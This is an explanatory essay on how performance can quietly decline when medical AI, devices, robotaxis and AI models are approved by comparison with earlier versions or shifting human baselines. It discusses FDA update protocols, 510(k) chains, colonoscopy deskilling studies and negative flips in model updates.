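A company can also produce a decline by trying many candidates. If a candidate is worse by exactly the margin, it has a 2.5% chance of passing. If the company tests 20 such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is

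1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

If the company did this ten times, it would get a bad version approved about four times. Each approval would mean a loss of 5 points, so the total loss would again be about 20 points.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a team builds 20 versions that all get 78% of cases right, and tests each on a different set of 1,000 cases. The highest score will average about 80.4% by luck alone, so the team would sincerely believe it had improved on an incumbent that gets 80% right. Testing the winner again on fresh cases would usually reveal the mistake, since its expected score would then be 78%.

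### A protocol for updating medical AI

In 2019 the FDA proposed letting companies update medical AI without a new review each time, as long as they followed a protocol it had approved in advance. The proposal didn't include a specific protocol, so Feng, Emerson and Simon set out to design one in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021). They worried that companies might release pointless updates to make their products look new, or to make it harder for competitors to compare their own products with one that kept changing.

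They treat a program's life as a long series of hypothesis tests. At each time step, the company proposes a new version, and the protocol compares it with earlier versions on newly collected cases. The cases have to be new because the company may have trained the program on the old ones. An update is acceptable if it is:

- worse by no more than the margin on every measure, such as sensitivity and specificity;
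- better on at least one.

Both measures can decline over successive updates even if each update must improve one of them. Suppose the margin is 5 points. One update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update is acceptable compared with its predecessor, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. If the pattern continues, both are down by 6.25 points after ten updates.

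To prevent this, Feng and colleagues count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with *any* version approved earlier, not just the latest. Their first policy, aACP-BAC (for "bad approval count"), limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time.

Gate-keeping limits the risk of wrongly approving a single candidate when it is compared with several earlier versions. It tests the candidate against the oldest approved version, then the next oldest, and so on, and stops at the first failure. A candidate is wrongly approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail. If each comparison has a 1% error rate, the chance of this is at most 1%, however many comparisons there are.

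**Alpha-investing**, named after the statistical symbol for a test's error rate, limits errors across many candidates. In the simulations, the policy allowed 0.2 bad approvals for every window of 15 time steps. Each candidate's test used part of this allowance, which became available again when the test left the window. Spread evenly over 15 candidates, the allowance would give each test an error rate of about 1.3%. A company that tested more candidates would face stricter tests, so it couldn't succeed just by trying often enough.

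If each step were a month, this allowance would permit at most one bad approval every 75 months on average, or about one every six years. An infinitely long window would keep errors from adding up without limit, but the policy would gradually use up its allowance without regaining any, and would eventually approve almost nothing.

The second policy, aACP-BABR, rewards progress. It names an approved version a *benchmark* if tests show that it is better than the previous benchmark. The expected number of bad approvals may then be up to

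0.2 × (1 + expected number of new benchmarks in the window)

A company that keeps proving improvements can therefore get updates approved faster. The formula counts benchmarks instead of approvals because a company could otherwise alternate between two equally good versions to collect approvals.

### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues compared their two policies with four simpler ones and ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 5 points. The table gives sensitivity figures from the paper's preprint, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019). The results for specificity were similar.

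| Policy | What an update must pass | Final sensitivity when updates gradually get worse | Final sensitivity when updates improve, then rise and fall | Average sensitivity over time when updates improve fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Blind | Nothing | No better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Reset | A test against the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
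| Baseline | A test against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| aACP-BAC | Tests against all approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| aACP-BABR | The same, with a reward for progress | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Bio-creep appears in the Reset row. When the company's updates kept improving one measure at the expense of the other, as in the example above, Reset approved about nine of them and lost 7 points. The two new policies approved about one update and lost 1 point.

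The Baseline policy also stopped the steady decline, but it did badly when the program first improved and then fluctuated. The original version was so poor that almost any later one could beat it, so Baseline approved about 42 updates, including many that lost earlier gains.

Reset did slightly better than the two new policies in that simulation, because the big improvements made bad updates easy to recognise and Reset's tests were less strict. This fits Everson-Stewart and Emerson's finding that comparing each drug with its predecessor often causes no bio-creep. But a regulator can't know beforehand which kind of updates a company will produce.

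The main drawback of the stricter policies is delay. In another simulation, the company retrained its program on a growing set of cases. Every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95% or 96%, but the average along the way was 92.2% for Blind, 84.0% for Reset and 82.5% for aACP-BAC. Most of the delay therefore came from testing updates at all, and protection against bio-creep added only a little.

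When updates improved fast, aACP-BABR's average was 1.4 points lower than Reset's. (The paper says that the final versions under these two policies differed by 4% on average, but the preprint's table gives both 80.2%.)

All these results come from simulated companies, and the guarantees assume that the patients and the data collection method stay the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated a changing population, in which a version that was worse on average sometimes looked better for a while. aACP-BAC then had an average sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. They recommend checking that the ranking of earlier versions stays reasonably stable before relying on their policies. They also exclude programs that affect the outcome they predict, for example by recommending treatment. With such a program, you can't simply run two versions on the same patient and see which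 was right.

They admit that their two policies can't control errors forever without a large loss in average performance over time. As one solution, they suggest letting a policy handle routine updates and having human experts do a full review every couple of years. This is sensible, especially since a review could also show whether the patient population had changed.

*Biometrics* published the paper alongside a discussion by Sherri Rose (2021). In a follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), Feng looks for approval rules that still control errors when the population shifts. The FDA describes research into approving updates by reusing one central set of test cases, because collecting new cases for every minor change may be impractical. Reuse saves money, but it can bring back the problem of lucky candidates, since a company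 that sees its score after every attempt can gradually fit its program to those cases.

### Equivalent to what?

Long before AI, American regulators were allowing medical devices onto the market by comparing them with older ones. Under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company can sell a new device if the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the *predicate*. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The predicate may itself have entered the market by comparison with an older device, in a chain that can go back decades.

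The 510(k) comparison is much looser than a non-inferiority trial. It has no fixed margin for how much worse the new device may be, and often involves no trial in patients. Devices could therefore get worse along a chain of 510(k) clearances without anyone measuring the loss at each step. The chain can also branch, because a company may claim equivalence to different parts of several older devices.

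The best-known bad example is the ASR, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), by Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, traced its ancestry through 95 devices. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes their conclusion that the 510(k) procedure had cleared a device "never shown to be safe and effective". After nine months, Australia's joint registry, which records how implants perform, showed that patients with an ASR needed repeat surgery more often than those with conventional hips. The difference later grew much larger. Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have caught the problem before the implant went on sale.

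Infection Control Today, reporting on their paper, explained that a company could cite as a predicate a device that its maker had voluntarily recalled, unless the FDA had ordered it off the market or a court had found it misbranded. A manufacturer could thus claim equivalence to a product that doctors had stopped using because it failed. According to UCSF (2013), Redberg wanted high-risk devices to go through randomised trials and pointed out that even the FDA's stricter approval route doesn't always require one.

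The hip's failure and bio-creep both come from judging a device by its resemblance to its predecessors without checking the end result. The hip isn't a pure case of bio-creep, though, because nobody showed that each of the 95 devices was slightly worse than the last. A new combination of parts can fail even if every part worked well in an older product.

### The ancestors of medical AI

AI devices now have their own chains. IntuitionLabs, a software company, counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices in September 2026, 96% of which had received 510(k) clearance.

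*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), by Muehlematter and colleagues, traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third descended from a device without AI in the first generation. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain. For example, a program that measures an organ might lead to one that looks for tumours in it. This change is more worrying than a small loss of accuracy, because the predecessor's record shows little about whether the new program can do its job.

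A later study, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), covers all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024:

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Devices cleared through 510(k) | 159 of 168 | 94.6% |
| Different predicates that used AI | 91 of 141 | 64.5% |
| Different predicates that had themselves come through 510(k) | 137 of 141 | 97.2% |
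| Devices whose public summary reported both sensitivity and specificity | 49 of 168 | 29.2% |

Almost every predicate had itself entered the market by comparison with something older. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, and at that pace ten generations would take only 22 years. Most public summaries leave out basic accuracy figures, so outsiders usually can't check whether performance has risen or fallen along a chain.

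Evidence about patient outcomes is even rarer. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices, only three of which had been tested on whether they improved patients' health.

None of this shows that AI devices are getting worse. The newer ones may well be much better, since the technology has improved so fast.

### The case for 510(k)

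The best argument for 510(k) is that a company shouldn't have to repeat years of research for a small change to a familiar product. If the only difference between a new scanner program and an old one is that the new one works with another brand of scanner, researchers would learn little from a large trial. The trial would also delay the new program, and patients would keep using the older product in the meantime.

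In 2024, the median 510(k) review of an AI device took 151 days, compared with 372 for the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device without a predicate. The difference of about seven months overstates the review time 510(k) saves, because new kinds of device are harder to review, but it leaves out the time a company would need to run a trial before applying.

All the devices were also in the FDA's middle risk class, so light review is more reasonable for them than it was for a hip implant. Muehlematter and colleagues found that only a few recalls might have affected the AI parts of the devices they studied.

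That last point is only weak evidence of safety, because a low number of recalls could mean either that the devices work well or that their failures go unnoticed. A patient whose hip implant fails is in pain and goes back to the surgeon, and a registry can count the repeat operations. But if an AI system misses a tumour that a better system would have found, the patient may never learn of the mistake, and it may not occur to anyone to blame the software.

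510(k) is therefore easy to defend for a single small step from a predicate with a good record, but much harder for a long chain in which nobody has checked the latest device against real outcomes. A regulator could keep the quick reviews and require a proper study every few generations.

### Updates approved in advance

In December 2022 Congress created a way to update a device without a new application each time. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA can approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device, and the company can then make the changes in the plan without asking again. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts:

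1. a description of the planned changes;
2. the methods for developing, testing and releasing them;
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The previous edition of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the company can test against criteria set in advance. The company will probably need a new application before releasing a significant update that doesn't follow the plan.

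The plan doesn't let a company turn its device into a different product. Healthcare Dive gives the FDA's example of a program that helps family doctors assess skin lesions. An update could let the program work with more types of camera, but a version for patients to use on their own would need a new application.

The most important rules for bio-creep are those that determine which version of aKind of program a new product is compared with. Suppose the FDA clears version 1.0 of a program, and the company then releases versions 1.1 to 1.5 under its plan. By law, a competitor that uses the program as a predicate can compare its own product only with version 1.0, not with the five updates, which the FDA never reviewed one by one.

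The company's own updates are also limited, because the FDA may clear a plan for them only if the 510(k) device would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. StarFish Medical, an engineering company that advises device makers, says the risk assessment should compare the modified program with the original and consider the combined effect of all the changes, which directly protects against losses that look small one at a time.

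However, the starting point can move if the company later applies for a new clearance, because version 1.5 becomes eligible as a predicate once the FDA clears it. The 2024 guidance states that the FDA would look at the current program's performance but didn't intend to re-examine whether updates made under the plan had been adequate. Suppose a company's testing criteria allow a loss of up to 2 points from the last cleared version, and it gets a new clearance every two years. If the FDA accepted the new performance each time, the program could lose 10 points in ten years. The FDA doesn't intend this, since it wants plans to contain changes meant to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, but a company can release a slightly worse version while trying to improve it.

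China's rule has a similar weakness. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, the Chinese regulator compares a program retrained on new data with the last registered version, not with the latest update. This is a good baseline, but the company needs a new registration only if the difference in performance is statistically significant. That is a bad test because small studies are less likely to detect a difference. A non-inferiority test would favor careful studies, because the company would have to show that the retrained program is not worse by more than a set margin.

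So far most companies don't use these plans. Only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had one.

### How to stop the slide

There are four main remedies for bio-creep. To see how they differ, suppose two programs have updates that each lose 2 points. Program A starts with a success rate of 80% and declines from there. Program B starts at 70%, improves to 90%, and then declines. The table shows how low each could fall if every test measured performance perfectly:

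| Rule for each update | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5 points worse than its predecessor | No limit | No limit |
| No more than 5 points worse than the original | 76% | 66% |
| No more than 5 points worse than the best version so far (a total loss budget) | 76% | 86% |
| As in the first row, but every fifth update must beat the last benchmark | 72%, then back to 80% | 82%, then back to 90% |
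| At least 75% (an absolute floor) | 76% | 76% |

**Testing against the original** is simple and works well for Program A. For Program B, it would allow a loss of 24 points from the peak, the same problem the Baseline policy had in the simulations. The hospital must also keep the original in working order, which is usually cheap for software, though an old program may not run on new scanners.

**A total loss budget** also protects improvements. The easiest way to enforce it is to test each update directly against the best earlier version, or against all of them, as aACP-BAC does. The budget eventually runs out, and the company then can't release a cheaper or faster version that is even slightly less accurate than the current one. Such a version would sometimes be worth having. The hospital could then increase the budget, but it would have to decide openly that the benefit justified the loss.

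If the best earlier version no longer exists, staying within a budget for total loss requires very large trials. To keep the total loss over ten replacements below 5 points, each one could get a margin of only half a point. With a success rate of 80%, a trial with a 5-point margin needs about 1,340 people per group to have a 90% chance of passing a replacement that is exactly as good as the incumbent. With a half-point margin, it needs about 134,000. Software can be tested with fewer cases because two versions can read the same scans. If exactly one of them is right in only 4% of cases, about 17,000 scans would be enough for the half-point margin.

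**Periodic proof of superiority** lets small losses add up for a while and then requires a proven improvement. If the current version can't beat the last benchmark, the hospital goes back to that benchmark. Patients bear the losses between checks. The rule is also hard for a mature product to meet. A trial would need about 33,000 people per group to have a 90% chance of proving an improvement from 80% to 81%, and a program that is already nearly perfect might never pass. A company might then lose a harmless update, such as a security fix, because the program hadn't also become more accurate.

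**An absolute floor** is the only one of the four that doesn't require an older version for comparison. It can prevent a disaster, but it would let Program B lose almost everything it had gained. It can also block a good update. If the hospital starts treating sicker patients, the current version's success rate might fall to 70%. An update that got 74% right would still fall below the floor, so the hospital would keep the worse program. When an update fails this test, the hospital should therefore look for something better rather than automatically keep the current version.

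For software, it is probably best to keep every approved version and test each update against the best of them. The hospital should also set a fixed limit on dangerous errors and ask outside experts to check every few years whether the tests still reflect its patients. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes a related approach. It bars developers from using a model as a reference if that model was itself judged safe by comparison with another.

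Remedies that rely on older versions work less well when the original incumbent was a person. A hospital can store version 1.0 of its AI system for decades, but the radiologists who read the scans before it may no longer be available for comparison. The hospital should therefore measure their performance while they are still doing the job, using a set of cases it can keep.

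## When the baseline itself changes

Imagine a robotaxi fleet that has 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, year after year. It would have been more dangerous than American drivers in 2019, safer than them in 2021 and more dangerous again in 2025. The national death rates in this table come from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), and the one for 2025 is still a projection:

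| Year | US road deaths per 100 million miles | The fleet's rate of 1.2 is |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.08 | 11% higher |
| 2019 | 1.11 | 8% higher |
| 2021 | 1.38 | 13% lower |
| 2023 | 1.26 | 5% lower |
| 2025 | 1.10 | 9% higher |

The constancy assumption fails when the incumbent changes while the fleet stays the same. People may get better or worse at a job, the job itself may change, or the replacement may change how people do it. This differs from bio-creep, in which a series of approvals makes the system worse.

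### Worse drivers, better cars

Americans drove about 11% fewer miles in 2020 than in 2019, but road deaths rose by 7%, so the death rate per mile rose by 21%. Smart Cities Dive cites AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety research that points to speeding, distraction and aggressive driving. The rate peaked in 2021 and then fell. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that it was 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 a year earlier.

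A regulator who takes the baseline from an unusual year can be too lenient. Cars 10% safer than the average driver of 2021 would have 1.24 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been 13% more dangerous than the average driver in 2025. An old baseline can also be too strict. In 2021, a regulator still using the 2019 rate would have rejected the fleet in the table, although it was safer than human drivers that year.

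Human driving can also become safer because cars improve. The British government is consulting on making 18 safety technologies compulsory in new vehicles, including emergency braking for pedestrians and warnings for drowsy drivers. The Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy* (2026) estimates that this would prevent more than 14,000 deaths and serious injuries over 15 years. That averages about 930 a year, or 3% of the 29,467 in 2024, though the benefit should grow as people replace their cars.

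The number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads has hardly changed since 2010, even though vehicle technology has advanced. A regulator therefore can't assume that human driving will keep getting safer, and should measure its safety every year.

### Different patients, different doctors

A clinic's detection rate can change when its mix of patients changes, even if every doctor works exactly as before. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors who performed colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI that marks possible polyps. In the first two phases, the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients having check-ups after earlier polyps or cancer, 30% of patients with symptoms and 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease.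 If these check-ups rose from 10% to 30% of a clinic's work and all its other patients had symptoms, its detection rate would rise from about 33% to 38%.

A group's detection rate also depends on which doctors do the examinations. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before they used AI and 36.3% after they had stopped. Most of this rise came from a change in the mix of doctors, because three with low detection rates did very few examinations in the last phase. If each doctor had kept the same rate as in the first phase, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%, so the rise is weak evidence that the AI taught them anything.

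The baseline can even change with the season. The US road death rate was 1.05 per 100 million miles traveled in the first half of 2025 and 1.15 in the second, so a pilot that runs from January to June needs a baseline from the same months.

These problems are fairly easy to fix if someone has recorded the details. The clinic can compare patients of the same type, and compare each doctor's results with that doctor's earlier ones, much as researchers match crash data by place and time.

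### When AI changes the doctors

The best-known evidence that a replacement can change what it replaces comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI in colonoscopy in late 2021. The AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

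The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main outcome was the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer:

| | Examinations | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

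Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

If the AI caused that fall, it also made itself look better. Someone who compared examinations with and without AI over the same three months would conclude that AI raised detection by 2.9 points. Yet doctors using AI found adenomas 3.1 points less often than the same group had found them before it arrived. (Either of these two differences could be due to chance.)

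Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in this way. That can't explain all of the benefit. A study of US veterans' hospitals and clinics largely avoided the problem by putting AI in 42 randomly selected facilities and comparing them with 97 others. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI still raised detection significantly.

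Lost skill would also leave the clinic without a good fallback. If the AI broke down, doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 than they did before the clinic started using it.

The Polish study doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. Its biggest weakness is that Poland suspended its national bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, just after the clinics introduced the AI. This freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

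Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference to the result, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Detection also fell most at the clinics where it had been highest, which may be partly because their earlier rates were high by chance.

The doctors seem more likely to have become less attentive than to have lost skill, since someone used to waiting for the AI to mark a polyp may search less actively when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues suspect something similar. Losing decades of skill in three months would be surprising. The patient would be worse off either way, but a hospital could probably restore attention faster than lost skill.

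Other studies are more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant fall in detection after doctors stopped using AI. Among the six experienced doctors, detection was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% afterwards, though the uncertainty allows for a fall of about 5 points. They point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their drop in detection may disappear once the AI is gone completely. That would reassure a hospital giving up AI permanently more than one whose AI suddenly fails.

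Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. They found no decline in performance in examinations without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* adds that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got even better, but notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

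In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing some skills needn't be harmful, because doctors who leave the constant watching to AI can concentrate on tasks such as inspecting the whole bowel and deciding which growths matter. They compare this to using a calculator. The argument is good where doctor and AI together do better than the doctor did alone, but the Polish figures show no sign of that. They also recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate checks of how doctors perform with and without it. Replying to these and other critics, the Polish researchers described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for proper trials.

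### Frozen, updated and counterfactual baselines

There are three ways to set a baseline over time:

- A **frozen baseline** is the incumbent's risk at a fixed date.
- An **updated baseline** is the incumbent's risk now.
- A **counterfactual baseline** is the risk there would be now if the replacement had never arrived.

If nothing affects the incumbent, all three baselines are the same. If the incumbent changes for reasons unrelated to the replacement, the frozen baseline goes out of date, but the other two still match each other. Those two differ when the replacement itself changes the incumbent.

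Suppose a hospital's doctors miss 20 of every 100 tumours in 2026. The hospital then gives most of their scans to an AI system that misses 18. The doctors get less practice and slowly get worse, while doctors at similar hospitals without AI improve because of better training. The table uses those other hospitals to estimate the counterfactual baseline:

| Tumours missed per 100 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
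|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Frozen baseline | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Updated baseline | 20 | 21 | 24 |
| Counterfactual baseline | 20 | 17 | 15 |

In 2030, the AI passes a comparison with the frozen baseline and does even better against the updated one. The AI hasn't improved, but its lead over the hospital's own doctors has tripled because their performance has declined. It fails against the counterfactual baseline, because patients would have been better off if the hospital had never installed it.

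Switching the AI off in 2030 would still be a mistake, because the hospital would have to rely on its present doctors, who miss 24 tumours in 100. It should keep the AI running while it retrains its doctors or looks for a better system. The counterfactual baseline is the right one for judging whether the replacement has made people safer, but the updated baseline shows what would happen if the hospital went back to its doctors today.

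An updated baseline can also understate the replacement's benefit. In the earlier example, impaired drivers did 5% of the city's driving and raised the average from 2 injury crashes per million miles to 4. Suppose robotaxis with 3 crashes per million miles take over all the impaired driving and nothing else. Over 100 million miles, crashes fall from 400 to about 205. But the remaining human drivers average 2 crashes per million miles, so the robotaxis look 50% more dangerous than people because the drivers they replaced are no longer in the baseline.

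This isn't yet a serious problem for American robotaxis as a whole, because they drive too small a share of the country's miles to affect the national crash rate much. It could matter much sooner in a single city, or for late-night trips.

A frozen baseline prevents anyone from lowering the standard by letting the incumbent decline. It is also the easiest to check. It works best for a few years at a time, with a fixed review date.

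### Britain's target and Britain's law

Britain uses two of these baselines at once. The Automated Vehicles Act uses a counterfactual baseline, requiring road safety to be better with automated vehicles "than it would otherwise be". The government's road safety target is a 65% cut in the number of people killed or seriously injured by 2035, compared with 2022–24. That baseline is nearly frozen, but the Department for Transport revises the historical figures every year because police forces have changed how they record the severity of injuries.

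Suppose about 30,000 people a year were killed or seriously injured in the baseline period, so that the target is 10,500. These two invented futures show how the target and the Act's aim can conflict:

| Killed or seriously injured in 2035 | Without automated vehicles | With them | 65% target | Act's aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other safety measures work very well | 9,500 | 10,000 | met | not met |
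| Other safety measures achieve little | 27,000 | 24,000 | not met | met |

In the first future, automated vehicles hurt 500 more people, but the country still meets its target because of better roads, stricter policing and safer ordinary cars. In the second, they prevent 3,000 deaths and serious injuries, but the country misses its target badly. The target is useful for judging road safety policy as a whole. It would be a poor test of automated vehicles, and the government doesn't propose to use it as one.

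The Act sets the better test, but it is harder to apply. If the 18 safety technologies become compulsory anyway, automated vehicles have to improve on the safety of human drivers who already have them. The effect will be hard to see in national totals at first. If automated vehicles took over 1% of driving and cut deaths and serious injuries on those miles by 80%, the yearly total would fall by about 240. It could easily change that much from one year to the next by chance.

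The Department for Transport is still working out how to monitor automated vehicles for the transport secretary's yearly reports. The best approach would be to introduce the vehicles in some cities before others, ideally in random order. The department could then compare the change in injuries in the first cities with the change in cities that don't have them yet. It would have to count everyone hurt on the roads, not just people in crashes with automated vehicles, since the vehicles might change how much people walk, cycle or drive.

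### When nobody does the job any more

A successful replacement may eventually leave no incumbent to compare it with. The simplest way to delay this is to keep a *concurrent control group*, in which people work without the new system during the same period. It is better to separate the groups by site than by room or day, because a doctor who uses AI in one room may carry the habits into the next. The American veterans' study is a good model because its control group shows how doctors perform with today's patients and equipment in places where the AI has had little chance to change how they work.

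If the AI is better, however, patients in the control group get worse care. A hospital could reasonably keep the group for a year or two while it is unsure which is better, but not for decades just to preserve a baseline.

A cheaper method is to keep a *retained human sample*, a small number of people who regularly do the job without AI. They can work on stored cases with known answers, so no patient's care depends on their work. To measure a miss rate of about 20% to within 3 percentage points, they would need scans of about 700 tumours. They could also take over if the AI failed, if there were enough of them. But over time they would become less typical of the old workforce. A few enthusiasts who keep reading scans by hand may be much better than the average doctor was, or much worse if they get too little practice.

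*Archived systems* can help even when the original incumbent was a person. Suppose that in 2026 doctors missed 20 tumours in 100 and version 1.0 of the AI missed 18 on the same scans. Ten years later the hospital has harder cases, and version 1.0 misses 27. If doctors would still miss about 11% more than version 1.0, they would now miss about 30. A new version that misses 24 is therefore probably better than doctors would be now, even though it misses more than they did in 2026. The estimate would be wrong if new scanners made the old software less accurate but didn't affect doctors, and such changes become more likely with time.

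Eventually an absolute threshold makes more sense. Nobody now judges a lift by whether it is safer than one with a human operator. The hospital can base the first threshold on the doctors' last reliable results and tighten it as better systems become available. It should set a separate threshold for each type of patient, or the AI could pass or fail just because the mix of patients had changed. If no doctor can take over any more, the hospital also needs a limit on how often the AI may be out of service.

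## Releasing a new version of a deployed AI model

A developer can test a new version of an AI model side by side with the version it replaces. But even perfect measurements of their average accuracy can miss harm from the update, because the new version can be right more often overall and still fail on questions the old one got right.

### Better on average, worse on some questions

Suppose a pharmacist uses a chatbot to check whether two medicines are safe together. Its maker tests an old and a new version on ten pairs of medicines:

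| | Pairs 1–4 | Pairs 5–6 | Pairs 7–9 | Pair 10 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | right | right | wrong | wrong | 6 of 10 |
| New version | right | wrong | right | wrong | 7 of 10 |

The new version has the better score, but it fails on pairs 5 and 6, which the old version got right. Researchers call each of these new failures a *negative flip*, or a regression. The new version's successes on pairs 7 to 9 are positive flips.

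The change in the score is the number of positive flips (questions only the new version gets right) minus the number of negative flips (questions only the old version got right), so it doesn't show how many of either there were. If accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, negative flips could make up anywhere from 0% to 8% of the questions. Over a million questions, that could mean up to 80,000 new mistakes.

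New mistakes can do more harm than old ones because people learn which answers to check. Suppose the pharmacist knows that the old version gets pairs 7 to 10 wrong and always looks them up in a reference book, so no wrong answer gets through. If the pharmacist keeps checking only those four pairs after the update, the new mistakes on pairs 5 and 6 will reach patients. The chatbot now makes three mistakes instead of four, but two of them get past the pharmacist, where none did before.

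Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that a more accurate update can make a person and an AI system do worse together. They called an update compatible if it stays right where the old version was right. Standard training methods didn't produce compatible updates, so the researchers added a penalty for errors the old version didn't make. This penalty can reduce accuracy somewhat.

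Allowing no negative flips would be too strict. It would apply the group rule to every question and block an update that corrected a thousand dangerous answers but introduced one trivial error. A developer could instead allow no negative flips on a short list of dangerous questions and a small number on the rest.

### Counting the flips

The term "negative flip" comes from research on programs that classify images. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), by Yan and colleagues, defined the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases. Later researchers have used other denominators. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also calculates what share of the new version's mistakes are negative flips, because the ordinary rate can never exceed the new version's error rate. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level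 LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) counts only cases that the old version got right. For the pharmacist's chatbot, these give very different figures:

| Negative flips as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 2 / 10 | 20% |
| Cases the old version got right | 2 / 6 | 33% |
| The new version's mistakes | 2 / 3 | 67% |

In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), Xie and colleagues found that regressions were common in language models even after very small changes to training. They tried two remedies: training the new model partly to imitate the old one, and combining several models.

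Larger models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates, some above 60%, when one language model replaced another. The highest rates need careful interpretation because, in tasks such as summarising a conversation, a slight drop in a numerical score can count as a flip. Flips were more common when the new model was only a little better than the old one, which is a concern for small, frequent updates, the kind developers may be tempted to test least. In one update from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2, an add-on trained for compatibility cut the rate from about 10.3% to 6.1%.

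The final stage of training can also cause regressions. *FlipGuard* (2024) proposes a method for preventing those that appear when developers train a model on people's preferences between answers.

The 2026 research on version updates tested whether signals available while a model is answering could predict which answers an update would break. None worked everywhere, so developers still need test questions with known answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the same measure to a different change, teaching a model to decline questions that nobody could answer. A model taught this way may also start declining questions it used to answer correctly.

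Some flips are due to chance, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If it has a 50% chance of being right on each of a tenth of the questions, and answers the rest consistently, running the same version twice will produce a negative flip rate of about 2.5%. A developer should measure this baseline first, by comparing two runs of the old version.

### The EU's safe reference models

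The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to manage "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025, which the European Commission describes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. According to the Commission's announcement, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying rules for new models in August 2026 and will gain it for existing models a year later.

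A signatory to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* normally has to carry out a full assessment before it releases a model. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they aren't. Appendix 2 of the Code's safety chapter reduces this work if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, called the *safe reference model*. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, explains the purpose using Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. If a company shows that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it should have little extra to do for them.

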